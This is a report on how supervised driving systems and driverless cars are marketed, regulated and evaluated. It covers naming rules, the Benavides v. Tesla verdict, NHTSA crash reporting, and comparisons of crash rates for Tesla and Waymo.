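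- It was also more confident in 7 of 18 ordinary driving situations, some of them beyond the system's abilities, such as slowing down for a tollbooth.
- Only 76% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system needs visible lane lines, compared with 96% of the DriveAssist group.
- Global Fleet Management reports that 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group.

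Participants then drove about 31 miles of motorway with the system on, which took about 35 minutes. Singer and Jenness had expected this to bring the groups closer together, but many of the differences persisted, and both groups became more confident. The smooth drive also undid part of the DriveAssist group's more cautious training, as the share who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%.

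The experiment changed the name, pictures and tone together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the name. Teoh's survey did isolate it, but measured only opinions. Together, the two studies are good evidence that both the name and the material around it matter.

### Whether better knowledge changes driving

Singer and Jenness emphasise the effects of branding on what people believed and said they would do. The clearest differences in actual driving were between the training methods. People who had ridden along for a demonstration found their training the most useful, but on the road they kept their hands and feet away from the controls the most and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system unexpectedly returned control. Showing people how well a system works apparently makes them more relaxed as well as better informed.

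The evidence that overselling changes behaviour is stronger. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who gave people introductions designed to raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 system. Those given the trust-raising version looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

It is less clear that accurate information makes people drive more safely. Some drivers in Victor's track experiment hit an object in the lane despite classroom training about such objects. Beggiato and colleagues (2015), whose work Singer and Jenness also review, had 15 people drive with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training unless they experienced them.

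An earlier study by Beggiato and Krems (2013) suggests that carmakers themselves benefit from describing their systems accurately. They gave 51 people correct, incomplete or overly negative descriptions of adaptive cruise control before three simulator drives. The people who had not been told about its problems started with high trust, lost it as they drove, and ended up trusting the system least. They could discover its limits safely in a simulator, but a driver on a road may hit a stationary car before learning that the system does not brake for one.

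Buyers also can't rely on salespeople to explain the limits. When researchers posed as customers at dealers for six brands around Boston, the explanations they heard varied widely, and many were inadequate or wrong (Abraham and colleagues, 2017).

### Rules on names and descriptions

Four sets of rules now restrict how carmakers may describe supervised systems.

| | What makers may not do | What they must tell drivers |
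|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities | How to use the system and what its limits are, free of charge and in addition to the manual |
| California | Use a name or marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous | The feature's name, functions and limits, in a separate notice at delivery or with an update that adds it |
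| Britain | Use reserved terms for a vehicle without authorisation, or confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself unmonitored | The marketing offences add no such duty |
| China | Advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" | What the system's limits are |

China's industry ministry announced its restrictions at a meeting with carmakers in April 2025, a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, is the only one of the four to make misleading marketing of this kind a specific crime.

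A ban on specific words is easy to enforce because an official only has to read the advertisement. But marketers can invent new ones, and the ban doesn't cover a video of a driver with her hands behind her head. California's test, based on what a reasonable person would believe, covers both, but applying it leads to long arguments about what people believe.

The California case against Tesla illustrates the delay. In 2022, before the newer law took effect, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of breaking general rules against misleading advertising by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had done so. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave Tesla time to change its marketing instead. In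 February 2026 it accepted that Tesla had done enough to avoid a suspension.

This was a licensing case, not a criminal one, although Electrek (2026) says Tesla was "found guilty of false advertising". newmobility.news' *Tesla's FSD lands in Europe via the Netherlands* (2026) reports that Tesla may no longer market "Full Self-Driving" in the United States without adding "(Supervised)". The department took more than three years to get the names changed, and Tesla kept selling cars during that time.

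Buyers who sue over advertising may also have to prove that they saw it, whereas a regulator enforcing a marketing rule can judge the advertising itself. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to decertify a class action by buyers who say it deceived them about self-driving, arguing that there is no evidence they all saw the statement on its website (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

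### From Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving

RDW had doubts about Tesla's names long before it approved FSD Supervised. In October 2016, a spokeswoman told Fortune (2016) that RDW was concerned that "Autopilot" could mislead people, but she was not sure whether RDW would act. Germany's transport ministry had just asked Tesla to stop using the term in advertising.

In November 2026, RDW approved renaming FSD Supervised to Tesla Assisted Driving. According to RDW, the new name appears on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. Welingelichte Kringen's *Tesla geeft rijassistent in Europa een nieuwe naam na kritiek* attributes the change to years of criticism that Tesla oversold the system as fully self-driving. Tesla had always denied that the old name gave that impression. Autoblog's *RDW pakt Tesla FSD hard aan* reports that Germany's transport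 minister, Steffen Bilger, had pushed for the changes.

The new name is much better because it describes what the system does. But RDW had approved the system in April under a name containing the words "Full Self-Driving", while publicly insisting that the car was not self-driving. If an authority has to explain that a product is not what its name suggests, it has a good reason to ask for another name before approving it.

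UA.News reports that RDW called the changes minor and stressed that the system works as before. Drivers who learned to rely on it under the old name will not necessarily watch more closely under the new one. The word "assisted" also does not make clear whether hands-off driving is allowed. Autoblog, a motoring website, told Dutch readers to keep their hands on the wheel, although the approval allows hands-off driving at most speeds. It also called the system "Autopilot". Owners can probably make the same mistakes.

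Names can also change meaning over time. The "Drive Pilot" in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class was a supervised system. Five years later Mercedes-Benz gave the same name to a Level 3 system that lets the driver read. Someone who moved from the newer car to an older one could make the dangerous mistake of reading while using the supervised system.

### What a display has to show

Once the car is moving, the display is the driver's main source of information. A driver with mode confusion may let the car drift out of its lane because they think the steering is automatic when it has switched off. They may also fail to brake for a stationary van because they think the car will brake, when only the steering is still automatic.

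To avoid this, drivers need to know which functions are active and what the system is about to do. Some systems can now overtake without the driver's confirmation, so drivers need time to check the mirror before the car changes lanes. They also need to know, preferably in advance, when the system will encounter something it can't handle.

Super Cruise has one of the clearer displays, with a light bar on the steering wheel in the driver's line of sight. These were its signals in the 2018 car that Singer and Jenness used:

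| Light bar | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Off | The system is not steering |
| Steady green | The system is steering and controlling speed |
| Pulsing blue | The driver is overriding the steering |
| Flashing green | The driver seems inattentive |
| Flashing red, with a sound or vibration | The driver must take control |

The display shows what is active but conveys the system's limits less clearly. The red light flashes in the same way whether the driver has looked away for too long or the system is handing back control for another reason, so the driver has to work out why. In the experiment, the light also came on without advance notice when the car handed back control near the end of the motorway, where its map of permitted roads ended. The car had the map, so it could have warned drivers a kilometre earlier.

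Many displays are harder to read. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of the 2017 E-Class, in which a small steering-wheel icon turns from green to grey when lane centring becomes inactive. Half first had a short introduction to the icons. Nearly everyone understood when the car had detected a vehicle ahead or changed speed. Most people, trained or not, had trouble understanding what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still beyond the sensors' range. Most of the untrained group also struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. Training helped many people notice this, but often they still could not explain why it was inactive.

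These volunteers had nothing to do but watch a video and answer questions about the display. Someone driving in traffic would probably miss more.

Owners are confused too. About 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users in the IIHS survey said their system had at some point switched off and would not come back on. Some had mistaken a brief suspension for a lockout. A driver who can't tell the two apart doesn't know whether the system is about to start steering again.

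### When the cameras cannot see

A display can only warn of a limit the system has detected. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects when its cameras' visibility is poor and warns the driver in time to respond. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis.

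The case was still at the engineering analysis stage in July. Electrek calls this "one step from a forced FSD recall", which is roughly right, but NHTSA can also close an engineering analysis without seeking a recall.

Drivers can see fog and glare for themselves, but they can't see how these conditions affect the car's cameras. A low sun may only annoy a driver with a visor and sunglasses while it blinds a camera, and a camera may also work well in light that a driver finds difficult. A general caution in the manual about bright light therefore leaves drivers guessing about when to take over. Only the car can report that a particular camera has lost its view, so a maker cannot leave this disclosure to the manual.

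### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury considered most of these questions in one case in 2025. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph limit and taking the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

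The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what Tesla had told McGee and what the car let him do:

| Tesla's message | What happened |
|---|---|
| The manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads | The car let McGee use it on an unlit two-lane road with junctions |
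| A message at each activation told him to hold the wheel and be prepared to take over | He looked down for his phone |
| A visual alert told him that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it | It appeared 66 seconds before the crash |
| The car withdrew Autopilot for the rest of a drive when he ignored warnings | This happened 23 times in three months, and he often stopped, shifted into Park and back, and carried on |

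The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning about any of them. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away and McGee was not looking at the screen.

McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs and that he was responsible for driving safely. He also thought that if a parked car was in the way, "it would stop and not hit it". He understood his responsibility but overestimated what the system could do, as did nearly everyone in Singer and Jenness's experiment.

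The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal Model S crash in Florida argued that Tesla's warnings about Autopilot were inadequate. They also argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers with a camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Judge Beth Bloom let the warnings claim go to trial, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). In Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025), the warnings appear unambiguous, and the complaint is that drivers could not easily access them.

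Tesla blamed the crash entirely on McGee. After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that its warnings were clear and repeated, that he never read the manual, and that an inadequate warning could not have caused the crash if he did not read it. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. During the trial, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked their expert, Mary Cummings, about Tesla's statement to NHTSA that Autopilot had the "most robust set of warnings" against misuse in the industry. She replied that she had seen no evidence for it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

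Tesla's point about the manual is strong legally but weaker on safety. If most owners do not read a long touchscreen manual, a carmaker can expect them not to know the essential limits it describes there.

Tesla also objected that the jury heard Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving, which McGee had not relied on. The court order records no evidence that he saw a Tesla commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", but he thought he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving a Tesla without using their hands.

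In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

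Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Part of the dispute is over how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that only Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages counts, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. The trial court counted the full $129 million, so the $200 million punitive award fell well within the cap. The plaintiffs told the court in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee about its safety, according to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

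The verdict is only an indirect test of disclosure because the jury could find Tesla liable for the design, the warnings or both. Tesla complains that nobody can tell which theory persuaded the jury. Earlier in 2025, in another Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner, a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. For now, carmakers can't be sure whether warnings like these will protect them in Florida.

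### Whether repeated warnings are enough

Carmakers reply that drivers already know their duty because they must accept a consent screen before first use, and they get a reminder whenever they switch the system on and a warning if they stop paying attention. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that warning people about obvious dangers, such as searching for a phone while speeding, will only teach them to ignore all warnings.

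The evidence largely supports the view that drivers already know they must watch the road. Singer and Jenness's participants and McGee knew this, and Google's volunteers had signed a promise to do it. Another reminder would probably have made no difference in any of these cases. Someone who switches the system on four times each working day already sees the same message about 1,000 times a year.

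But this also weakens the reply, because carmakers are repeating the part drivers already know. McGee needed to know that his car might not stop for a vehicle parked beyond the end of the road, and the BlueCruise driver in San Antonio needed to know that cruise control would not brake for a stationary car at his speed. Neither danger is obvious to someone whose car has braked for other vehicles hundreds of times. Carmakers could replace some general reminders with a few specific ones, such as "will not brake for stopped cars above 65 mph", shown when the driver first reaches that speed.

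Even a specific warning will lose its effect if nothing ever happens to confirm it. Building the limit into the car, where possible, is more reliable. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, only 70% of those who had the demonstration knew that Super Cruise needs a limited-access highway, compared with 97% of the others. Not knowing this was harmless, because the system would not have switched on anywhere else.

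## Crash reporting and what the data show

After a crash, the driver may say that the car was driving, while the maker says that the driver was responsible. Knowing that a supervised system was on does not settle the matter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about traffic violations, shows how much more investigators need. For each crash, NHTSA wanted a timeline that began 30 seconds before the first violation and covered:

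- which automation was on, and whether it had a fault
- which signals, signs and lane markings the system detected, and whether it read them correctly
- what the system planned to do, and how it showed this to the driver
- each alert and its purpose
- how the system classified the driver's attention, and whether it detected hands on the wheel
- what the driver did with the steering, brake and accelerator

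NHTSA also asked Tesla whether it thought an attentive driver could have intervened. A gap in the timeline can change the answer. For example, a driver who never brakes for a red light looks careless if the timeline omits a screen display showing that the car had detected the light and was about to stop.

### The Texas house crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight across a T-junction and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to Fortune (2026).

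Three days later, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account on X (quoted in Transport Topics, 2026). He wrote that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, had reached 73 mph, and was still pressing it after the crash. On 15 July, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gave preliminary findings from the car's data. The driver had switched on FSD Supervised and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

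The driver had switched the system on, as he said, but he had also overridden it, as Tesla said. Without the recorded data, the death might have been attributed to self-driving software on the driver's word alone. For more than three weeks, the only public account of those data came from Tesla, which the woman's family is suing.

The pedal data explain the speed but not why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake. The data also do not establish whether the technology should have detected the end of the road and stopped, as the family claims. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

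### What American companies must report

NHTSA learns of most such crashes through its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes involving supervised systems and automated driving systems (ADS). The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers any crash in which the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the Texas crash counts despite the override. At 70 mph a car travels about 940 metres in that time. NHTSA keeps the window this long to allow for handovers and mode confusion.

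The 2025 version, in force since 16 June of that year, cut the requirements in several ways:

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day for some reports | Five calendar days |
| Supervised system, car towed but no injury, airbag or pedestrian involved | Report | No report |
| ADS, minor damage | Report any damage | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the ADS vehicle did the hitting |
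| Several companies linked to one crash | Each reports | One report, unless they have different information |
| Updates | At set intervals | Only when something important changes |

Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For an ADS, the deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes the changes as an effort to streamline reporting and focus on critical safety information. Consumer Reports, the consumer testing organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that it no longer covers some crashes and does little about companies that under-report.

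Dropping minor crashes saves work, and NHTSA says that "fender benders" seldom give its investigators much useful information. But it also makes earlier and later crash counts hard to compare. Other road users often hit stationary ADS vehicles, and companies no longer have to report many of those minor collisions. A company's crash count could therefore have fallen after June 2025 even if its cars drove exactly as before.

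In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA asks the White House budget office to renew approval for the reports and estimates that companies will file about 3,700 initial reports a year on supervised systems and 5,400 on ADS. NHTSA refused most of the changes commenters proposed, including reports of near misses. It plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

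Crash reports filed under the order are hard to compare across companies. A company has to report only the crashes it learns of, and it will learn of more if its cars transmit data automatically. The reports also do not include mileage, though NHTSA can ask for it once it opens an investigation. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also acknowledges that companies sometimes misclassified supervised systems as ADS, and vice versa.

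### Recorders and reports outside the federal system

UN Regulation 157 instead requires a recorder in the car. It records the time of each event relevant to who was driving: switching the system on or off, a takeover request and its reason, an override by the driver, an emergency manoeuvre, a serious failure, and the start of an automatic stop. These records would quickly show whether a takeover request came before a crash, but not whether the system had detected the other vehicle, because they do not include what the sensors detected.

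| Rules | What they cover | What the company must record or report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Supervised systems and ADS | Individual crashes | NHTSA, then the public with redactions |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Time-stamped events in the car | Whoever national law allows |
| UN Regulation 171 | Supervised systems | Safety-critical occurrences, plus periodic reports | Approval authority |
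| UN Regulation 185, expected January 2027 | ADS | Performance on the road, plus stored safety data | Authorities |
| California's long-standing test rules | ADS under test | Collisions within ten days, disengagements once a year | State, then the public |

The 02 series of amendments to Regulation 171 specifies the data that the periodic reports must contain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those data could eventually supply the evidence China's representative asked for in January. But the reports go to approval authorities, which do not have to share them.

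In the United States, the public can download thousands of crash reports, but no federal rule requires a car to record what its supervised system was doing. Federal rules standardise the data from ordinary crash recorders but do not require makers to install them. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB asked NHTSA to close this gap in the recording rules.

EU law also does not require independent investigations of serious road crashes, as it does for serious accidents in aviation, rail and shipping. Some countries investigate selected road crashes, while in others the police investigate, mainly to establish who broke the law. No central body is responsible for connecting crashes in different countries that involve the same error by a supervised system.

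### The argument over confidentiality

American companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three parts of a crash report that would help an outsider most: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the narrative of what happened. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the problem again in November, asking how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the public page for NHTSA's inquiry into FSD in poor visibility were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

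Companies argue that the details have commercial value. When The Washington Post went to court for the redacted fields, Tesla replied that competitors could use them to work out how well each version of its hardware and software performs. Publishing the details could also be unfair, because a version that millions of people use will have more crashes than one that hardly anyone uses, and a newspaper could easily present the first as more dangerous.

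Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that researchers and the public need the narratives to understand how a crash happened. NHTSA says that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it will keep reviewing what companies have marked confidential.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping source code and detailed sensor logs confidential. Their case is weak for the field that records whether a system was operating within its intended conditions. A "no" in that field reveals no engineering details, and publishing the answers would show how often people use a system outside those conditions. Comparing versions of a system by crash counts alone would be unfair, but publishing the mileage for each version would solve that problem better than withholding the versions.

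Full narratives would not be enough either, because the companies write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the published ADS narratives and compared the results with the fixed fields of the same reports. The damage showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of those narratives that way. A fixed field named a police agency in 512 reports. In 237 of these, the narrative never mentioned the police, and the model classified the crash as not needing a police report.

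### Crashes with supervised systems

NHTSA's largest review of a supervised system, which led to the Autopilot recall, ended in April 2024. NHTSA examined 956 crashes and excluded about half, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or insufficient data. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Another 145 involved a loss of grip, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds.

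This is strong evidence that drivers over-relied on Autopilot, but it does not include a crash rate. Drivers who look away also crash in ordinary cars, and NHTSA did not count the crashes that Autopilot prevented.

NHTSA's more recent inquiry concerns mistakes by the software. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the case in October with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and covers about 2.9 million Teslas. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles, in some cases after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other drivers complained that the car had crossed into oncoming lanes or gone straight on from a turning lane.

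By December the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla got an extension until 23 February 2026 to answer NHTSA's questions. Tesla's general defence is that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene, so NHTSA is asking whether they were able to. When a car stops properly at a red light and then sets off again while it is still red, the driver gets very little warning and has just seen the car behave correctly.

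The visibility inquiry suggests that the crash counts may be incomplete. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling, as described by Tesla, prevented the company from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes. NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. The delay may not have been a breach, because the deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, but Electrek notes that NHTSA is separately investigating Tesla's reporting practices.

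Insurance data avoid the reporting problem, because insurers record claims whether or not a system was on. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW models with and without supervised systems. They found little sign of a benefit beyond that of features such as emergency braking. Nissans with the supervised system had fewer rear-end crashes, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers seldom use the system, so something else about those cars or their owners probably explains it. These were early systems, and the result may not apply to systems that handle junctions.

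### Tesla's figures and the effect of road type

Tesla publishes much more favourable numbers. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles driven in Teslas when it was not in use. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Autopilot cuts the crash rate per mile to about a sixth.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas is sensible, since it removes differences in the age and equipment of the cars. It does not remove differences in the roads. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The invented figures below show what that alone can do:

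| | Motorway | City streets | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of miles, system on | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of miles, system off | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Crashes per million miles, system on | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.56 |
| Crashes per million miles, system off | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.10 |

This system makes crashes 20% more frequent on both kinds of road, but the increase is visible only when the data are separated by road type. The overall figures show half as many crashes with the system on because nine-tenths of its miles are on the safer roads.

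The definition of a crash also matters. Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deployed, and attributed them to Autopilot if it had been on within five seconds of impact. If a driver took control six seconds before impact, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving, while NHTSA's order would still link it to the system. NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes, so Tesla's count also leaves out most collisions.

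Autopilot could still have a safety benefit, though a smaller one than published, and none of this proves that it is dangerous. Tesla has the data to analyse motorways and city streets separately and to compare similar drivers. Until it lets outsiders do so, the headline ratio deserves little weight.

### Waymo and human drivers

The evidence on driverless cars is much better, at least for Waymo. The company publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates, and its cars have no driver who might prevent crashes the system would otherwise have had.

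*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, as were those involving a single vehicle. No type of crash was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

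Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55. This implies that Waymo had about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With a count that small, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately.

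Waymo sets its own benchmark, which is an obvious worry. It applies a 32% correction that raises the human figures, because people do not report every injury crash to the police. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo, reached a similar result by its own method. It compared 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, with injury crashes 81% less frequent for Waymo. Austin was an exception, with a rate 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo opened its public service there only in 2025, so this figure probably comes from very few miles.

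Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims provide a direct test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used two benchmarks:

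| Compared with | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| The latest human-driven cars, with modern driver assistance | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The gap was almost as large for newer cars with modern driver assistance, so the objection fails for these claims. However, they were liability claims, which depend on who was at fault as well as how often cars collide.

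### How the definition of a crash reverses the result

Infobae reports that Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes in six months, according to federal records. That total includes very minor contact, because NHTSA's order covers it. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that 43% of Waymo's collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

According to Jang, IIHS judged that only 21.6% of the Waymo crashes it examined were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's rate for crashes that serious is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. If the 21.6% share applies to that rate, the rate for all of Waymo's reported crashes would be 1.28 ÷ 0.216, or about 5.9. Comparing 5.9 with 4.06 would wrongly make Waymo look 46% worse than human drivers, because it would count all of Waymo's reported crashes, however minor, but only police-reported crashes for people.

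Even a well-defined crash can give the wrong impression of who was responsible. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The crash belongs in Waymo's record because a car that brakes oddly could cause such collisions, but it would be wrong to read it as a death that the software caused.

Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind. For human-driven vehicles, the two are equally common. The difference could be partly due to driverless vehicles braking so sharply that others run into them. Jang found no sign of this in how often driverless vehicles were stationary when hit from behind, but this is only an indirect check.

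### Empty cars and towed cars

Unlike a private car with a human driver, a Waymo taxi can travel with nobody inside to be injured, which affects comparisons of injury rates. Jang found that about half of the driverless vehicles that crashed were empty. In the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the ADS cases and 66% of the human-driven ones. The ADS figure was 44% when only occupied vehicles were counted, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the difference.

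Crash rates also depend on whether empty miles are counted. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If half of the miles in the IIHS study had been empty, Waymo would have had about 2.6 crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is 37% below the human rate, compared with 68% when all miles are counted. Human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, so the fairest comparison for a city would be with other taxis.

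Treating towing as a sign of a severe crash also makes driverless cars look worse than they are, because companies send a tow truck for any car that cannot resume driving by itself, even one with almost no damage. In Jang's data, only the ADS vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed.

### Tesla's driverless taxis

Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies, whose sensors, software and operating conditions differ. Jang found that one filter for driverless crashes in the federal files returns 455 Waymo incidents and only one from any other company, because Cruise, a former rival, filled in the reporting form differently. Someone who used that filter could easily mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

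The most important gap in the crash data is Tesla's service. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the service has about 1,000 cars, which a September petition alleges speed past schools. NHTSA lists four incidents and no crashes under the petition. Those counts come from one complaint and some videos, so they do not mean that the fleet has had no crashes.

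If each Tesla taxi drove as far as a Waymo taxi, 1,000 of them would cover about 50 million miles a year, the same distance the IIHS study covered. A proper comparison should therefore be possible soon, if Tesla publishes its mileage and separates miles driven with an employee on board from those driven without one.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

California's test rules produced a different statistic, the number of disengagements, or times a test driver or the system itself ended automated driving. Miles per disengagement, which journalists have often used to rank companies, is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how cautious the drivers are and where they drive.

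Suppose one company tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They take over ten times in 1,000 miles, and one of those takeovers prevents a crash. Another company tells its drivers to wait, and they take over twice in the same distance, both times to prevent a crash. The second company's software would have crashed twice as often, but its published takeover rate is five times lower. The company could lower that rate further by testing on empty suburban roads.

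Ranking companies by how often their drivers intervene rewards them for discouraging interventions, which a safety regulator should not want. The worst failure of supervision, in which the driver sees no problem and does nothing, may not appear in the data. Waymo's old method of replaying interventions in simulation was more informative.

### Comparing the designs

The records now provide fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars, which have no human monitor, have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the places where they operate. Evidence from Waymo's researchers, insurance claims and IIHS all supports this, and the gap is too large for any single correction to remove. The finding is limited to one company, and to city streets because Waymo's analysis leaves out motorways.

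There is no comparable evidence for supervised systems. Investigations have established that some drivers rely on them too much and that some versions break traffic rules, and either problem can cause deaths. These investigations do not show whether a car with such a system crashes more or less often than the same car with only emergency braking. The insurance studies suggest that the difference was small for early systems.

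Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over, have almost no crash record because they are so rare. Among features that assist a human driver, automatic emergency braking has the best-measured benefit, based on the PARTS study of front-to-rear crashes. The study compares human drivers with and without this feature, so it cannot show whether a person should be driving at all.

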